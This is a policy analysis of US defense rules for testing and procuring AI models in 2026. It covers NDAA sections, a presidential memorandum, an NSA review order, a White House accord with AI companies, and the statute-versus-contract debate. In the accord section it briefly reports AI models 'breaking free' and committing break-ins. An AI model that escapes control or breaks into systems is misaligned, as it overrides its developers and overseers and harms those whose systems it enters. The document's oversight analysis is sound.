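| Rule | Who must act | Deadline | Does it bind the vendor? | Known progress by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 act, section 1533: assessing AI models | A team led by the department's AI chief | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | No | Framework and assessments not yet due |
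| 2026 act, section 1513: security rules for AI suppliers | Secretary of Defense | None for the rule; update to Congress by 16 June 2026 | Yes, once the department imposes it | Still awaited in July; unclear since |
| 2026 act, section 1512: AI cybersecurity policy | Secretary of Defense | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 | No | Unclear |
| June memorandum: clauses against unapproved changes | Military and intelligence agencies | None | Yes, once in a contract | Unclear |
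| June memorandum: weapons directive and AI governance policy | Secretary of Defense; OMB and a committee on national security systems | 3 September 2026 | No | Unclear |
| June memorandum: assurance strategy, test methods and faster buying | Secretary of Defense and intelligence officials | 3 October 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Order of 2 June 2026: review before release | National Security Agency | Not known | No, developers volunteer | Unclear |
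| White House accord | Six AI and chip companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Only by their own promise | Not yet due |
| 2027 act | Congress | None | Not yet law | New House text dated 8 December |

### The 2026 authorization act

The annual defense authorization act sets policy for the Pentagon and authorizes its spending. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in it.

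Section 1533 comes closest to a testing requirement. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team led by the department's AI chief must write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, with performance standards, testing procedures and documentation requirements. The framework must also let the department rely on other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering.

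The department must then assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or the department's business, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil would probably qualify, but a targeting tool with 40 users would not, even if its mistakes could do great damage. Basumallik and colleagues criticize this gap because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

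All of these duties fall on the department. Congress set no passing score, and nothing in the section stops officials from buying or keeping a model that does badly. The timetable is also slow. A developer that releases a new model every four months will release six between the act's passage and the deadline for the assessments.

The framework is due two weeks before OpenAI's agreement ends and about six weeks before the other three 2025 agreements do. If the team finishes on time, officials could use the framework to decide whether a prototype deserves a production contract, though they may make those decisions without it if it is a few months late.

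Section 1513 is more likely to change what vendors sign. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls it "an important first". According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must develop security standards for AI and then amend its procurement regulations, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow them. The standards must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft and incident reporting, and should extend the existing cybersecurity certification where feasible.

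The section applies to any company with a "contract or other agreement" to develop or host AI for the department, so Congress seems to have meant it to cover OT agreements. Since an amended procurement regulation would not automatically apply to those agreements, the department would need to take some "similar action", such as ordering its officials to write the same terms into every OT agreement for AI.

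Security rules would still miss a model that omits important facts simply because it summarizes badly. The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and Basumallik and colleagues suspect, based on Hegseth's January memorandum, that the department will favor speed.

Section 1512 is narrower. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI, including standards for testing and auditing systems against manipulation (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)).

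Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department met the 2026 deadlines, because the act mostly requires it to report to Congress and not to the public. For example, section 1535 required a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of one by 30 June.

Congress was much more direct in Section 1532 of the same act, which prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. However, a ban on named suppliers is easier to write than a reliability test.

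### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework that required tests before high-impact uses. That would mean agencies lost the old testing rules immediately, while the replacement policy was not due until September.

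The part most useful to a buyer that wants tests concerns changes to models. It requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement probably reflects Emil Michael's fears about Anthropic.

The requirement goes further than GSA's civilian clause, which lets a vendor report a harmful change up to a week after making it. The department would decide before the change took effect, and could repeat its tests first. If, for example, a model missed 3 important facts in 300 test documents and the updated version missed 12, the department could keep the old version. But the memorandum does not make approval depend on a test result, so officials could approve every update without reviewing it.

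The requirement may also conflict with OpenAI's agreement, which leaves the company "full discretion" over the safeguards around its model. If a new filter counts as a material modification, the department would have to reopen the agreement to comply.

The memorandum separately calls for "rigorous" testing and evaluation to ensure that AI systems are reliable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The text contains no error rates, and officials would still have to decide what to require of a model in each use.

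Some of that detail was due by 3 October. By then, the Secretary of Defense and intelligence officials had to prepare a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices, and submit standard methods for testing AI. They also had to revise procurement so that agencies could quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors, and they could build the tests into this faster process. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether officials would coordinate the procurement review with the assessment team that Congress had ordered.

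A new policy on AI in national security systems was due by 3 September and should match OMB's civilian rules where appropriate. Those rules require agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, so the policy could restore much of what the memorandum removed, although it would bind agencies and not their vendors.

The department also had until 3 September to update its directive on autonomous weapons. If the new version requires less testing, OpenAI could argue that its contract, which cites the 2023 version, still holds its models to the older standard. Section 1061 of the 2026 act adds a modest check by requiring the department to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive and explain why.

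It is unclear whether officials met these deadlines. They could have finished on time without releasing anything, because the White House reviews the strategy and the testing methods before publication, and officials only have to publish the methods "where appropriate".

The memorandum also requires the secretary to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The requirement also covers their work as subcontractors. Officials can grant waivers of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

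Reliability is among those policies, so in theory a company that kept delivering unreliable models could lose its work. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) treats the power as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is more natural, because "conduct" is an odd word for a model's error rate. The firm also expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Until they do, nobody can use the memorandum to make the department test anything, because it creates no rights a court could enforce.

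### The June order and the September accord

Trump signed an executive order on AI security three days before the memorandum. According to Klare, the order authorizes the NSA to decide which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models" and to set up a process for developers to submit them for government review before release. Developers take part voluntarily.

A review before release would let evaluators start work early, which would help a department that wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. It would not replace tests of particular military tasks. Klare describes no penalty, in purchasing or otherwise, for a developer that does not take part in the review. The department could create one by buying only reviewed models.

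The White House accord came about in a similar way. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep getting federal contracts. Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

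Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors will check.

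The accord carries no publicly stated consequences for purchasing. Anthropic is one of the six companies, yet the department still excludes it. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection are not among the six, but they have agreements to supply the department's classified networks. Joining therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for winning defense work.

The accord shows that leading developers will accept outside checks, at least on paper, when the president asks, but it is weaker evidence of what the department could obtain as a customer. The companies had other reasons to agree, including embarrassment over recent break-ins by their models, and an audit of internal controls may demand little of them. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without testing whether its model can summarize an intelligence report.

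A voluntary promise is also hard to enforce. If a company dismissed its auditor in 2027, the government could complain publicly or threaten it in some other way. If the contract required an auditor, the department could stop paying. It could get that protection fairly easily by making a current audit report a condition of staying on GenAI.mil.

### The 2027 authorization act

The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, and the full House passed it in July on a mainly party-line vote (Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026)). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. Democrats objected to the military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost, according to MeriTalk.

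The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means House and Senate negotiators have reached a deal. Its title on research and testing includes headings for an improved alternative route for testing some acquisition programs and a pilot project on data security for AI systems. Going by these headings, neither provision seems to impose a testing duty on AI vendors.

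The chambers' summer drafts contained more on AI contracts, though negotiators may have changed or dropped any of it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sets out the main provisions:

- The House would create a department-wide program for reporting and fixing AI incidents (section 1502) and a framework for deploying AI rapidly (section 1523).
- The House would base decisions on OT prototypes on performance, speed and "capability alignment" (section 823).
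- The Senate would require competition when the department buys AI models, and would protect it from dependence on a single vendor (section 1637).
- The Senate would require security standards for AI agents (section 1642) and public reporting of OT agreements on the same basis as other contracts (section 817).

The House change to OT prototypes could matter most for the four awards. "Performance" could include a model's error rate, which would give officials a reason to measure it. But speed would also count, and an official could use it to justify limited testing. The Senate's reporting rule would make OT agreements easier to find but might not reveal their safety terms, since public contract records usually give sums and dates without the text.

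### Statute or negotiation?

A president can end a presidential policy quickly, as Trump did with the 2024 testing framework in one sentence of the June memorandum. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements unless Congress has put them in statute.

Toh and Ayoub want rules that cover a military AI system from purchase to deployment. They cite autonomous drones that American startups sent to Ukraine, which were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. Ukraine did not rely heavily on the drones, but Toh and Ayoub warn that American forces could endanger civilians by building similar tools into their main combat operations. A contract, like a law, could have required realistic trials of the drones, so the example is a stronger argument for testing than for legislation.

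Their argument about influence is stronger. They report that industry leaders increasingly help make policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees the technology they sell. A vendor in a private negotiation helps write its own test, while a proposed law or regulation gives rivals and independent experts a chance to object.

A statute that requires testing also prevents officials from bargaining it away. An official under pressure to deploy a model within 30 days might otherwise give up a two-week test to get the vendor's signature. Optional terms don't provide this protection. Section 6602 of the 2026 act tells intelligence agencies to develop template contract terms on data rights and compatibility, but doesn't require anyone to use them. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* questions how strongly agencies will insist on them.

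The best argument for negotiation is speed. OpenAI and the department agreed on further language on surveillance within days of their February amendment, while the 2026 act allows about two years for assessing models. Negotiators can also fit a test to the task. A law that allowed a 5 percent error rate would be far too lax for medical doses, and perhaps too strict for an initial sort of satellite images that analysts will check. Basumallik and colleagues accept that thresholds set in legislation might soon be out of date and hard to adjust.

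Fixed rules might also drive vendors away. Bowne's research found that AI firms prefer flexible, negotiated contracts. In 2026, trade groups similarly warned that a Senate proposal to limit defense contractors' share buybacks would push commercial firms out of the market. Those groups have an interest in saying so, and cloud companies accepted the department's strict security rules despite the cost. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI argues that purchasing rules like section 1513 instead give vendors a commercial reason to design secure products, though ARI isn't neutral either, because it campaigned for that section. The risk of losing vendors is probably greatest for work that few frontier developers want, such as drone swarms.

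Congress could keep much of this flexibility by requiring the test and letting the office that buys the model set the pass mark. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, takes roughly this approach for "high-consequence" uses such as support for lethal targeting. Before deployment, an official of at least under secretary or similar rank would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system realistically and documented its known limitations. The secretary would normally notify Congress 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The bill has not become law, and it places the testing duty on the department.

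Someone would also have to check compliance with such a duty, and that may have become harder. According to Crowell & Moring, an order Trump issued on 20 November requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications the administration considers privileged. If a committee asked a vendor for its test results, the White House might therefore intervene before the vendor answered.

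Congress could also put pressure on vendors by tying large follow-on production contracts to test results. A senior official must already make written findings before the department awards a follow-on production contract worth more than $100 million. Congress could require an additional finding that the model met a standard the department set before testing it. The four 2025 agreements expire in June and July 2027, so Congress would have to make the change before then to affect what follows them.
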